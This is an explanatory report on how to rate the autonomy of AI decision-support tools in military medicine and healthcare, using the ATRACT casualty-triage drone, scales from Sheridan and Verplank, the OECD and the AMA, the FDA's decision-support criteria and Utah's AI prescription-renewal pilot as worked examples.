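# Levels of autonomy and the risk of harm from AI decision-support tools in medicine and the military

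## Decision-support tools, autonomy and harm

AI decision-support tools describe a situation, predict how it will develop or recommend what to do, and leave the decision to a person. Doctors use them to read scans and to spot patients whose condition is worsening. Armed forces use them to sort intelligence and, according to several reports, to propose targets. Someone has to set each tool's level of autonomy, meaning how much of a function the machine carries out without a person's decision. A higher level can save time when a soldier is bleeding or a commander is under attack, but it also removes chances for a person to notice that the machine is wrong.

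ATRACT, short for "A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage", is a British project to develop a drone that helps a medic decide which of several wounded soldiers to treat first. It is intended for frontline medics who can barely move between casualties and have to choose among them in the first ten minutes after injury. The University of Portsmouth (2023), one of four universities involved, announced that the project had over £850,000 in public research funding and said it was needed because changes on the battlefield had made the usual evacuation by helicopter impossible. Edge Hill University, which led the work, lists the project as running from April 2023 to April 2026.

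### What the drone senses and who decides

*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines drone video with readings from body sensors. A small drone films the soldiers from above, while a chest strap on each soldier measures heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement and sends the readings by radio to a base station. Software cuts each person out of the video, follows them from frame to frame, and pairs the clip with the right chest strap. This matching is difficult because soldiers cross paths and leave the picture, and a mistake would assign one soldier's readings to another. One neural network reduces the clip to 512 numbers, a second reduces the sensor readings to 128, and a final stage uses both sets to pick a category. The system is designed to grade each casualty's injury as low, mild or severe.

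The medic decides what to do about the grade. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) leaves the triage category, the treatment and the order of evacuation to qualified people, and rules out any life-or-death clinical action by the drone itself. The project's checklist for developers, *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* (Lee, Kenning and colleagues), adds that medics must be able to override the system.

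The drone is a decision-support tool. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three kinds of support in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A tool can describe, by filtering and flagging information; predict, for instance where enemy troops will move; or recommend, by proposing a course of action or nominating a target. One tool may do any or all of these. For the drone, "breathing fast, lying still" is a description, "will lose consciousness within minutes" would be a prediction, and "treat this man first" would be a recommendation. A medic can check the description by looking at the man, but could check the prediction only by waiting, and there is no time to wait. The distinctions are also less clear in use. An injury grade is a description, but a screen that lists four casualties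 with the severe one on top also recommends an order of treatment.

### What the tests covered

Ahmad and colleagues tested much less than the whole chain. They had no wounded soldiers to film, so healthy young cadets acted out six scripted actions: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, walking and then collapsing, crawling, and running. The first four counted as injured and the last two as uninjured.

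Acting out an injury changes how a cadet moves, but it doesn't make the cadet's heartbeat resemble that of an injured person. The team therefore trained a generative model on the records of more than 90 intensive-care patients and used it to alter the cadets' readings. They used the pattern of bleeding for arm injuries, cardiac arrest for collapse, and brain injury for head injuries.

The team's own lightweight network identified the correct action 85.7% of the time with the reshaped readings. Its accuracy was 71.4% with the cadets' raw readings, the same as with video alone, and 25.6% with heart rate alone. A heavier video network, which other researchers had already trained on large collections of footage, reached 85.7% with or without the reshaping. Both networks identified limping, collapsing, running and crawling correctly every time. Their errors were on the other two actions: the lightweight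 network misclassified an arm injury as a collapse, and the heavier one misclassified a head injury as an arm injury.

These figures deserve less weight than their decimal places suggest. Apart from the 25.6%, every overall accuracy the team reports is a multiple of one seventh (85.7% is six sevenths and 71.4% is five). That would fit a very small test set, possibly only seven clips, though Ahmad and colleagues do not give the size in their main text. If it was seven, the reshaped readings got only one more clip correct.

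Recognising an action is also a different task from setting a priority, and more clips would not change that. *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones* (Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for triage from the air, developed with advice from international experts. The procedure checks for major bleeding first, then for walking, consciousness and signs of life, and only then assigns a colour-coded priority. A soldier clutching his arm may have a graze or a severed artery, and "arm injury" is the correct label for both. Using 85.7% in a risk estimate as the chance that the drone ranks a casualty correctly would therefore misread the experiment.

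The team leaves thermal imaging, larger-scale data collection and integration with medics to future work. It reports no trial in which medics used ATRACT's output, so how often they would notice a wrong label is unknown. Lee and colleagues had written in February 2026 that the drone system had not yet reached its testing phase and that this version would not go into service. A comparable American system is further along in at least one respect, because real medics have received its output in a demonstration. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes the event, which the University of Maryland staged for an audience. Two drones and three robot dogs spent ten minutes locating and assessing the victims of a mock pile-up, represented by role players and manikins, and sent the results to the tablets of medics waiting to go in.

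### Three things that move the risk

Lee and colleagues claim that the risk in a medic's judgement varies with the system's level of autonomy, its function, and whether the medic becomes over-reliant on it. Their position paper cites a general article on AI and human flourishing for this claim and includes no measurements of its own. The claim is best read as a list of factors to examine, and it works well for that purpose.

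Start with the level. The usual shorthand places the person relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if a person approves each action, on the loop if a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if a person does neither. Suppose the drone's software has ranked four casualties. With the medic in the loop, the evacuation crew sees nothing until the medic accepts the ranking. With the medic on the loop, the ranking goes to the crew at once and the medic can cancel it. With the medic out of the loop, the crew sets off and the medic finds out later. ATRACT's designers chose the first arrangement. (Lee and colleagues gloss "in the loop" as direct human operation, which is narrower and fits their own drone less well, since software does the sensing and the grading.)

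Autonomy levels apply to individual functions, so a single drone can have several. It might fly its search pattern without approval but need approval for its ranking of casualties. Lee and colleagues nonetheless cap the whole system at "Autonomy Level 3" without naming a scale, so the 3 could mean quite different things. They also expect later triage drones to reach higher levels. Others are already studying what that would take. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that this British defence laboratory ran in October 2025 with methods from the American research agency DARPA. Participants reviewed the triage choices of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would hand decisions over to that medic, which goes further than taking advice. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

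Function matters because the same level of autonomy can cause different harm in different tasks. A drone that searches for the wounded on its own wastes minutes if it does so badly, but one that ranks them badly can send the only medic to the wrong man. Lee and colleagues worry about a more drastic change of function, in which someone uses the sensors that find the wounded for surveillance or targeting. The level of autonomy could stay the same, but the possible harm would be far greater. A medical unit that commits acts harmful to the enemy also loses its protection under the Geneva Conventions.

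Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a tool's output without the checking it needs. It is harder to specify than the other two items on the list, the tool's level of autonomy and its function, because designers cannot write down how carefully a tired medic under fire will read a tablet. The stated level of autonomy, which is set out in the documents, can therefore differ from the level in use, at which people actually work with the tool. If the medic accepts every ranking at a glance, the drone ranks casualties by itself, even though it is called a support tool. Casualties can also die from the opposite failure, mentioned by Lee and colleagues, in which a medic ignores the drone when it is right.

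### Hazard, severity and probability

In risk assessment, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. One hazard of the drone is that the software grades a soldier with arterial bleeding as lightly injured. The harm is what happens to the soldier as a result.

Severity is how bad the harm would be, in this case death. Probability is how likely the harm is over a stated exposure, such as a hundred casualties or one mission. Without the exposure, a probability can't be compared with anything. Using the software's error rate as this probability is a mistake, because a wrong grade leads to death only if the medic accepts it, goes to somebody else first, and comes back too late.

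A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk class to each combination of two graded variables, usually severity and probability. For the drone, "death" combined with "occasional" might be classed as high risk, and "short delay in treating a sprain" combined with "occasional" as low risk. Lee and colleagues drew their own matrix for AI-supported triage.

In this scheme, the level of autonomy mostly affects the probability of harm. A soldier's death from bleeding is equally severe whether software or a medic chose the order of treatment, but the level of autonomy changes how many chances people had to prevent it. The estimate also needs a baseline, so the drone's errors have to be compared with what the medic would have achieved without it. Lee and colleagues point out that losing five of ten casualties might count as poor performance in a fairly calm setting, while saving one of ten under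 enemy fire could count as a success.

### Two paths from an error to a harm

Blanchard and Bruun compare advisory tools for targeting with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Both can make the same mistake, such as classifying a civilian as a combatant. An autonomous weapon that makes this mistake attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, a risk Blanchard and Bruun call direct. The risk from an advisory tool is indirect, because the civilian is harmed only if a person believes the classification and acts on it.

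The two paths call for different safeguards. For the weapon, people have to set limits in advance (on the types of target, the area and the duration) or keep a switch that stops it. For the advisory tool, Blanchard and Bruun argue that the key safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. In the drone's recorded error, for example, it applied the label "collapse" to a man who was standing and holding his arm. A medic who sees the video can disregard the label. If the same label automatically sent a vehicle to fetch the man, the vehicle would set off before anyone had checked.

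Decision-support tools can still be dangerous even though they cause harm only indirectly, through a person's decision. That person protects civilians only by actually judging what the tool recommends, and Blanchard and Bruun describe how automation bias and speed work against this. Speed is often the reason for buying the tool, but making more decisions in an hour leaves less time for each. At worst, the operator passively approves every recommendation, and the advisory tool in effect becomes an autonomous weapon. Sometimes a change of setting is enough to remove the operator's decision. In manual mode, the American Patriot missile system detects and selects a target but leaves the operator to engage it; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself.

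The indirect path also leaves out missed casualties, a gap that matters more for triage than for targeting. "Believes it and acts on it" fits a false alarm, where the user can see a mark on the screen and doubt it. But if the drone misses a soldier lying in a ditch, the medic receives no output about him, treats the others, and never makes a decision about him. Blanchard and Bruun do count incomplete information among the faults of advisory tools, and they note that a tool which prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees. However, their remedy is a user who can challenge the output, which helps little when there is no output to challenge. A medic can catch a wrong label by looking at the casualty, but finding a missed casualty means searching the field again, which is the work the drone was supposed to save.

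## Assigning a level of autonomy, function by function

ATRACT's drone would search by itself but only advise on whom to treat, so each function needs its own autonomy rating. The scales in use differ in what they measure and how they number their levels.

### Ten levels, from manual to automatic

The best-known scale comes from a review of how people control the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Later writers mostly quote the list as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) worded it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The list below paraphrases that version.

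| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only if asked |
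| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if the computer's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

The steps between levels are very unequal. From level 2 to level 4, the computer only narrows the options. Failing to respond has opposite effects at levels 5 and 6. If a medic is too busy to look at the screen, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 10, the computer acts in every case, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. The person is "in the loop" at level 5, "on the loop" at level 6, and "out of the loop" from about level 7. The numbers only rank the levels, so averaging them is meaningless. For example, it would be wrong to describe a tool with one function at level 2 and another at level 10 as a "level 6" tool.

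The list also leaves out where the options come from. If the drone offers the medic three casualties to choose from, its autonomy looks like a modest level 3, even when the software has missed a fourth casualty.

### Rating four functions separately

Parasuraman and colleagues filled this gap by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. With the drone, filming the field and reading the chest straps are information gathering, grading an injury is analysis, picking the first patient is choosing an action, and treating him is carrying it out. The ten levels above apply mainly to the last two functions.

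Information gathering can itself be automated to different degrees. A machine can highlight some of the information and leave the rest in view, or it can filter the information so that the person sees only what the machine selected. A medic who gets the full video with boxes drawn around the casualties can still spot one the machine missed, which isn't possible with only a list of casualties.

Parasuraman and colleagues also meant their 2000 paper to help designers choose levels. They argue that automation changes people's work as well as taking some of it over, so they first judge a proposed level by how it affects a person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how easily the parts of the system fit together. A drone that surveys the field reduces the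 medic's workload, but a medic who stops surveying it may lose track of where everyone is, which becomes a problem when the drone fails.

Researchers dispute how well the model predicts such effects. In a reply to a commentary by their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what people observe there. The four functions are still useful for listing who does what, but they are less reliable for predicting what a medic will do once the drone arrives.

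The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a shorter scale in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). It has four levels of "action autonomy":

- **No action autonomy:** the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it.
- **Low:** the system acts if a person agrees.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person vetoes.
- **High:** the system acts without any human involvement.

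These levels have names rather than numbers like the others, and each is defined by what happens by default. They also distinguish two arrangements that people often call "human in the loop". The software has low action autonomy if it sends the ranking to the evacuation crew once the medic taps "accept", and none if the medic has to radio the crew himself. In the first case a careless tap takes effect immediately, while in the second the medic has to put the decision into words.

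### The procedure

The four-function model supplies a way to divide up a tool, and the OECD levels supply a way to rate the parts. Together they give a procedure that works for a hospital tool as well as for a military one:

1. List the tool's functions, including those that never appear on a screen.
2. For each function, ask who acts if nobody intervenes.
3. Ask how long a person has to intervene.
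4. Ask what that person can see at the time.
5. Record a level for each function, with the name of the scale and the conditions under which the level holds.

A function's provisional level depends on who acts by default. For a function that only produces information, acting means passing the result to the next step, so software that does this without anyone's approval has acted.

Too little time to object can raise that level. To use a veto, a person has to notice the message, look at the evidence, decide and reach the control. Suppose the software sends a vehicle unless the medic objects within 20 seconds, and the medic needs a minute to tighten a tourniquet. This is nominally medium autonomy, but the medic can't use the veto during that minute, so the record should list the autonomy as high for that time.

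The level may rise again depending on what the person can see. A veto is of little use to someone who sees only the word "severe" and has nothing to compare it with. The test is whether anything on the screen or in the scene in front of them would look different if the software were wrong.

The record should include the conditions in which a level of autonomy applies, because the appropriate level changes with place and time. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a post from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy West Point, says that approving each action depends on a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. It cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. The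 post proposes that commanders tie levels of autonomy to certified capabilities and to mapped areas, each with its own risk class and time limit. People would then make the decision earlier, before anyone knows who will be in the area.

The three assumptions are a useful check even if one rejects the remedy. For every function that needs approval, the record should include what the tool does when the link drops. A tool that stops has a different level of autonomy from one that carries on, even if the two behave identically while the link works.

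### The drone, one function at a time

The table applies the procedure to the drone on the assumption that it flies its own search route. A qualified pilot flew the drone when the team collected data, and Ahmad and colleagues describe a drone that searches for and locates casualties but don't specify who would steer it on the battlefield. The levels are the OECD's, except that "acting" here also includes passing on information.

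| Function | If nobody intervenes | Time to intervene | What the person can see | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the search route | The drone flies on | Seconds near an obstacle, longer in open air | Live video | Medium |
| Finding and following people | The software passes on whoever it finds | None in practice | Video, if the screen shows all of it | High |
| Matching each person to a chest strap | The software passes on the match | None in practice | The match, without the alternatives | High |
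| Grading the injury | The grade appears on the screen | Until the medic relies on it | Video, heart rate, breathing rate | High, open to correction |
| Choosing whom to treat first | Nobody makes the choice | As long as the casualties can wait | The grades and whatever the medic can see himself | None |
| Treating and evacuating | Nothing happens | As long as the casualties can wait | The casualty | None |

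The drone is advisory in the two rows that people argue about, and it works alone in three of the other four. That is acceptable, since nobody could approve every frame of a video. But it limits the medic's authority, because he decides whom to treat from a list that software has drawn up, using readings that software has matched to soldiers. If the software mixes up two soldiers' chest straps, the medic sees a plausible heart rate beside each man and has no reason to object.

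Several answers depend on details that the designers have yet to settle or publish. Ahmad and colleagues give their network's inference time as 87 seconds but don't state how many clips that covers. If it is the time for one casualty, it would use up a good part of the ten minutes for which they designed the system. They report that the straps' radio signal works within 300 yards, so the table also needs a version for soldiers farther away. Their interface shows the video and the body readings along with the result, so the medic can check the result against them. Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the network's output, showed that the background had partly influenced its results for arm injuries. A medic who knew that would discount an "arm injury" label in a cluttered scene.

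The level of autonomy also depends on who else receives the output. In the workflow that Lee and colleagues describe, the soldiers' vital signs and positions go to both the medic and medical teams at the command post. Suppose the command post also receives the injury grades and sends a vehicle whenever a grade is "severe". A person still approves the dispatch, but from miles away and with less information than the medic has. The evacuation row would then need a second entry.

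Lee and colleagues recommend that the drone keep some fixed limits whatever instructions it receives, to guard against an enemy who imitates a commander's voice. These limits include casualty priority rules that nobody can override, yet their checklist requires that medics be able to override the system. The two requirements are consistent if the fixed rules block only remote commands and the medic on the spot can still override them. If the rules also bind the medic, the software has high autonomy over part of the choice of patient, and the "None" in the table is wrong.

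The same exercise works for hospital software that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan and moves that scan to the front of the queue. The software only advises on the diagnosis, because a radiologist still reads the scan. But it reorders the queue by itself, and nobody checks on the patients whose scans it moves back. A manufacturer who describes the whole product as "decision support" has rated only its diagnostic function.

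### Capability and authority

A tool's level of autonomy measures only its authority, which is what people allow it to do without their approval, and not its capability, which is what it can do. The drone's networks recognised limping and running every time in the team's small test, but that accuracy doesn't give the drone authority to dispatch anyone. A crude timer that dispatched a vehicle ten seconds after every alarm would have a lot of authority and hardly any capability, so it would need closer supervision than the drone.

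People confuse the two because the same verbs are used for both. According to the caption of the workflow diagram in the paper by Lee and colleagues, the drone carries out "intelligent triaging", but according to the text, the medic makes the final decision on priority. Someone rating the drone from the caption would put it several levels too high. The project's name also contains the words "Robotic Autonomous system", although the checklist opens with a disclaimer that the system is not fully autonomous.

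The same confusion arises about future systems. Better sensors and networks may make a more autonomous triage drone possible, but somebody would still have to decide to let it act without asking the medic, and that decision needs its own justification.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a method for sorting an organisation's AI systems into risk tiers, divides authority into two parts and scores them separately. The "autonomy" score measures how closely people supervise the system, and the "action authority" score measures what the system may do, from reading and advising, through creating and changing content, to executing transactions. A program that summarises patient records all night with nobody watching scores high on autonomy and low on action authority. A program that can order drugs, but only after a doctor approves each order, scores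 low on autonomy and high on action authority. A single level would wrongly present the two programs as equal or rank one above the other.

### What "Level 3" means

ATRACT's ceiling of "Autonomy Level 3" has no stated scale. The sentence that sets it cites an article by Haesevoets, Van Hiel and Bostyn on the ethics of AI decision-making in military contexts, but does not attribute the level to that article. Ahmad and colleagues give no numbered level in their description of the system. In the project's checklist, Lee and colleagues tell developers to establish defined levels of autonomy and to find out whether users can switch between them, but do not define any levels there. Readers have to infer what Level 3 means from the candidate scales.

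| Scale | What 3 means | More autonomy is |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 wording | The computer suggests one option, which the person need not follow | Higher |
| The same scale, 2000 wording | The computer narrows the options to a few | Higher |
| SAE J3016, for self-driving cars | The car drives itself in set conditions, and a person takes over on request | Higher |
| The five-level scale in Liu and colleagues | The system leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences | Higher |
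| MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard | The middle of a range from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact) | Lower |

Only the two versions of the Sheridan and Verplank scale fit the project team's description of the medic's role. At level 3 on the car scale, the drone would run the triage until it asked for help. On the five-level scale that Liu and colleagues adopt from Feng and others, the drone would take the lead. On the American military standard, a ceiling of 3 would rule out less autonomy instead of more, because higher numbers mean less autonomy there.

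The choice between the two wordings of the scale can determine whether the drone passes inspection. A screen that puts the most severe casualty at the top of the list in effect suggests one patient. That is level 3 in the 1978 wording, which is within the drone's ceiling, but level 4 in the 2000 wording, which exceeds it.

Numbers from different scales therefore can't be compared, and converting them is risky even when the directions match. The car scale describes who is driving, while the Sheridan and Verplank scale describes who chooses among options, so anyone converting between them would have to invent equivalences. It is safer to rate the function again by asking who acts by default. A usable version of ATRACT's ceiling, which a tester could check without knowing any scale, would read: "When the medic is choosing whom to treat, the software may suggest one casualty but may not act on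 the suggestion."

### One number or a profile

People keep using single numbers for good reasons. A regulator can write a rule around one, such as "no system above this level without outside review", and a soldier can remember it. Liu and colleagues cite the car scale as proof that levels can support regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. In their own method, the user picks one of five levels, and the highest, at which the person can only monitor, automatically puts the system in the high-risk tier. A profile with six rows is harder to write into law and easier to manipulate, since a manufacturer can split a worrying function into pieces until each looks harmless.

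Every vehicle on the car scale, however, performs the same function, driving, so the number always refers to the same thing, which is not true for a triage drone. The level also matters less in the method of Liu and colleagues than it first appears to. The method uses twelve other scores, and a single "high" on any of them also puts the system in the top tier. The drone would probably be in that tier because it handles soldiers' medical data, whatever its autonomy. Levels 3 and 4 are supposed to move borderline cases from low risk to medium, but the rules leave no borderline cases, because any score of 2 already makes a system medium risk and a system without one is low risk.

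Medicine supplies a strong argument for the profile. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, defines autonomy separately for each task and distinguishes reasoning about a patient's care from acting physically on the patient. A robot that performs ultrasound scans may do both. Wu and colleagues want a high-confidence outline of an organ, a low-confidence triage recommendation and an uncertain movement plan to trigger different responses. If the whole robot had a single autonomy label, all three would trigger the same response, and the robot would either interrupt the clinician constantly or continue when it should have stopped. The review also calls for clear roles, so that the records show who started a task, who approved an escalation and who stepped in when something went wrong. Roles can only be this clear if somebody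 has rated the tasks separately.

The profile should therefore be the working record, and anyone who needs a single rating should derive it from the profile by a stated rule. A good rule is to quote the level of the function that the audience has to make a decision about, and to name that function and the scale. If another function runs unsupervised and could cause a death, the same sentence should mention it too. For the drone, the short form would be "No action autonomy (OECD) in choosing whom to treat; finds and grades casualties without supervision." Quoting the highest level in the table would work poorly, because almost all software performs some step unsupervised and nearly every tool would be rated "high".

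## How medicine classifies the autonomy of AI tools

Medical bodies have their own classifications and define "autonomous" differently from one another. In American medical billing, software that can only advise a doctor may count as autonomous.

### The American Medical Association's classes

The American Medical Association maintains CPT, the codes American doctors use to report their services to insurers. Its *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI-supported services by the software's output and the role of that output in care, regardless of the underlying technology.

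| Class | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Presents relevant data, without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | Derives a score, index or category, without interpreting it | Uses the result as one element of a decision |
| Autonomous, Level I | Interprets the data and recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
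| Autonomous, Level II | Prepares to act on its own conclusion | Can stop the action before it begins |
| Autonomous, Level III | Starts the action by itself | Reviews performance and can intervene |

GI Genius, software that marks possible polyps on live colonoscopy video, fits the assistive class because it doesn't compute a score and the doctor still has to judge the tissue. For 2025, the AMA added an augmentative code for analyzing electrocardiogram measurements, as it reported in *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*. Screening software for diabetic eye disease belongs in the autonomous class.

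The AMA classes software as autonomous once it takes over the interpretation, whereas the OECD's levels depend on how much of the action it takes over. ATRACT's injury grade (low, mild or severe) is a category derived from video and body readings, so it would be augmentative under the AMA's scheme. If ATRACT also displayed "treat this man first", it would be recommending a specific intervention, which would make it autonomous at Level I. The medic would have the same authority as before, and the OECD level for choosing the patient would still be "none".

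The AMA's editorial panel revised the definitions in May 2026. Applicants and reviewers had wanted a clearer boundary between assistive and augmentative software in particular, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The two categories are still close. For example, a message that a scan is "suggestive of" a disease is assistive and a risk score for the same disease is augmentative, though a busy doctor might treat the two alike.

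The new wording of Level II matters more for safety. The earlier text, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, allowed Level II software to initiate treatment with an alert or a chance to override it. The software must now give the clinician a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it begins. A 20-second window would hardly be a reasonable opportunity if it opened while a medic was tightening a tourniquet.

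### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), which screens adults with diabetes for damage to the retina without a clinician reading the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. The AMA had a single AI-classified code in 2021 and has since accepted 43 across its three classes, some of them in ophthalmology.

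Under the AMA's current definitions, the software has Level I autonomy because someone still has to act on its recommendation. That rating suits a referral better than an all-clear, because a specialist will examine the referred patient's eyes and discover a false alarm. If the software misses the disease, the patient goes home for a year without any clinician having looked at the photographs. Similarly, when the drone fails to see a soldier in a ditch, no person checks for the mistake.

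### Six levels for dentistry

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts the idea of the self-driving car scale to dental practice, with levels from 0 to 5.

| Level | Who decides | Who oversees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, human-controlled | The clinician | The clinician, by doing the work | Reading an X-ray unaided |
| 1, assistive | The clinician | The clinician, continuously | Software that marks findings on an X-ray |
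| 2, advisory | The clinician, who approves or rejects | The clinician, before anything happens | An implant plan that awaits approval |
| 3, conditional | Clinician and AI share authority | The clinician, who starts the task, watches and can interrupt | Robotic guidance along an approved path |
| 4, high | The AI, within a narrow domain | The clinician, at set checkpoints and when the AI escalates | Prototype software that monitors tooth aligners, revises the plan and prepares new ones |
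| 5, full within its context | The AI | The institution, afterwards | A hypothetical unit for simple screening or treatment |

Shujaat places the main threshold at Level 3, where software first acts on the patient or the workflow instead of informing someone. At this level, the clinician authorises an aim and the machine carries it out. The typical human error also changes. At Level 2, a dentist may approve a bad plan through automation bias, while at Level 3 the dentist may fail to interrupt a robot that is operating outside the conditions its makers validated it for.

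The AMA's labels don't match those in Shujaat's dental scheme. The AMA's augmentative class and its autonomous Level I would both fall under dental Level 2, so a recommendation labelled "autonomous" on a billing form would be "advisory" in Shujaat's table.

Shujaat rates each function separately, as the drone procedure does, and ties each level of autonomy to a "clinical operating domain". The domain states the setting, the kind of patient, the medical procedure and how long the result can be reversed. A level that suits healthy adults may be too high for children, who move more during imaging and whose jaws are still growing.

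The relative-risk column in the paper's table of levels, which rises steadily from "minimal" at Level 0 to "very high" at Level 5, is the weakest part of the proposal. Shujaat notes that planning the stages of an aligner and cutting bone carry very different risks at similar autonomy, and he warns against reading the progression as a strict link between autonomy and risk. He also describes the whole framework as conceptual, with no empirical validation or formal consensus. The table's columns on decision and oversight are usable now, but a risk assessor shouldn't copy a risk grade from it.

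### Where the FDA draws its line

The FDA needs an answer to a different question, namely whether it regulates the software at all. It regulates medical devices, and a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support out of that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the guidance in which the agency explains how it reads the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

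1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's data or trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decision with recommendations and does not drive the decision.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

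Two law-firm articles, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), set out the wording of criteria 1 and 4. The short versions of criteria 2 and 3 follow the training provider CITI Program.

Criterion 4 comes closest to a test of autonomy. For example, software might advise a doctor to raise the dose of a heart drug. If it shows the patient's latest potassium and kidney results and the guideline it applied, the doctor can work through the same reasoning and reach a different answer, but if it shows only "increase dose", the doctor can only accept or reject the advice. The rating procedure for the drone includes a similar question about what a person can see at the moment of intervening.

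But the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, not whether doctors carry out the review. It therefore applies only to the stated level of autonomy, rather than the level in use.

Criterion 1 concerns the kind of data a tool analyses, not its autonomy. An American version of ATRACT would fail it because the software analyses signals from a chest strap, so it would be a device even if the medic could easily check the grade. GI Genius fails for the same reason, although it only draws attention to a patch of tissue. Device status is therefore poor evidence that a tool has much authority, and an exempt tool's errors are not necessarily harmless.

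The National Law Review reports that the FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, without seeking public comment. *FDA's 2026 CDS Guidance Redefined the Boundary Between Regulated Software and Non-Device* (Chen, 2026) mentions a further version dated 29 January, but the FDA's page gives only the month.

The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool had to present more than one option to stay outside regulation. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, by the insurer Medmarc, explains that a tool with one recommendation still counts as a device, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules against it if it meets certain conditions. Among other conditions, the software must meet the remaining three criteria, and the recommendation must be the only clinically plausible one for the patient. The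 update also adds examples, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

This lets a tool move from offering a few options to suggesting only one, which is level 3 to level 4 on the 2000 wording of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, without the usual regulation. Doctors then lose the reminder that a choice exists, which a list of three treatments would give them, and everything depends on their review of the basis for the single suggestion. Somebody also has to judge that no other option is plausible, and an error in that judgement would be hard to see on a screen that shows one option.

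### Utah's prescription renewals

Criterion 3 covers advice to professionals, and CITI Program notes that tools for patients are generally devices. But Utah is testing a tool for patients that may eventually act without a doctor's approval. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws don't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah officials waived the requirements. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, so a program that renews prescriptions can receive less federal scrutiny than one that marks polyps.

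The pilot is also unusual because it produced results with patients. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies of AI systems that work through medical tasks in several steps, and found that the research still relies largely on benchmarks and controlled tests.

Utah signed its agreement with the health technology company Doctronic on 6 January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of twelve months, requires monthly reports and lets the state end the pilot at any time. When a patient requests a prescription renewal online, the software verifies the medication, asks about side effects, allergies and whether the drug still works, and checks for interactions. It then either proposes a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

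Doctronic's AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The list of permitted drugs had 191 entries, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

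The officials' letter describes three phases. The ratings in the last two columns apply the OECD and AMA definitions to that description.

| Phase | When a doctor reviews | OECD level | AMA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Low | I |
| 2 | Soon after the software issues the renewal | High | III |
| 3 | A random sample, after issue | High | III |

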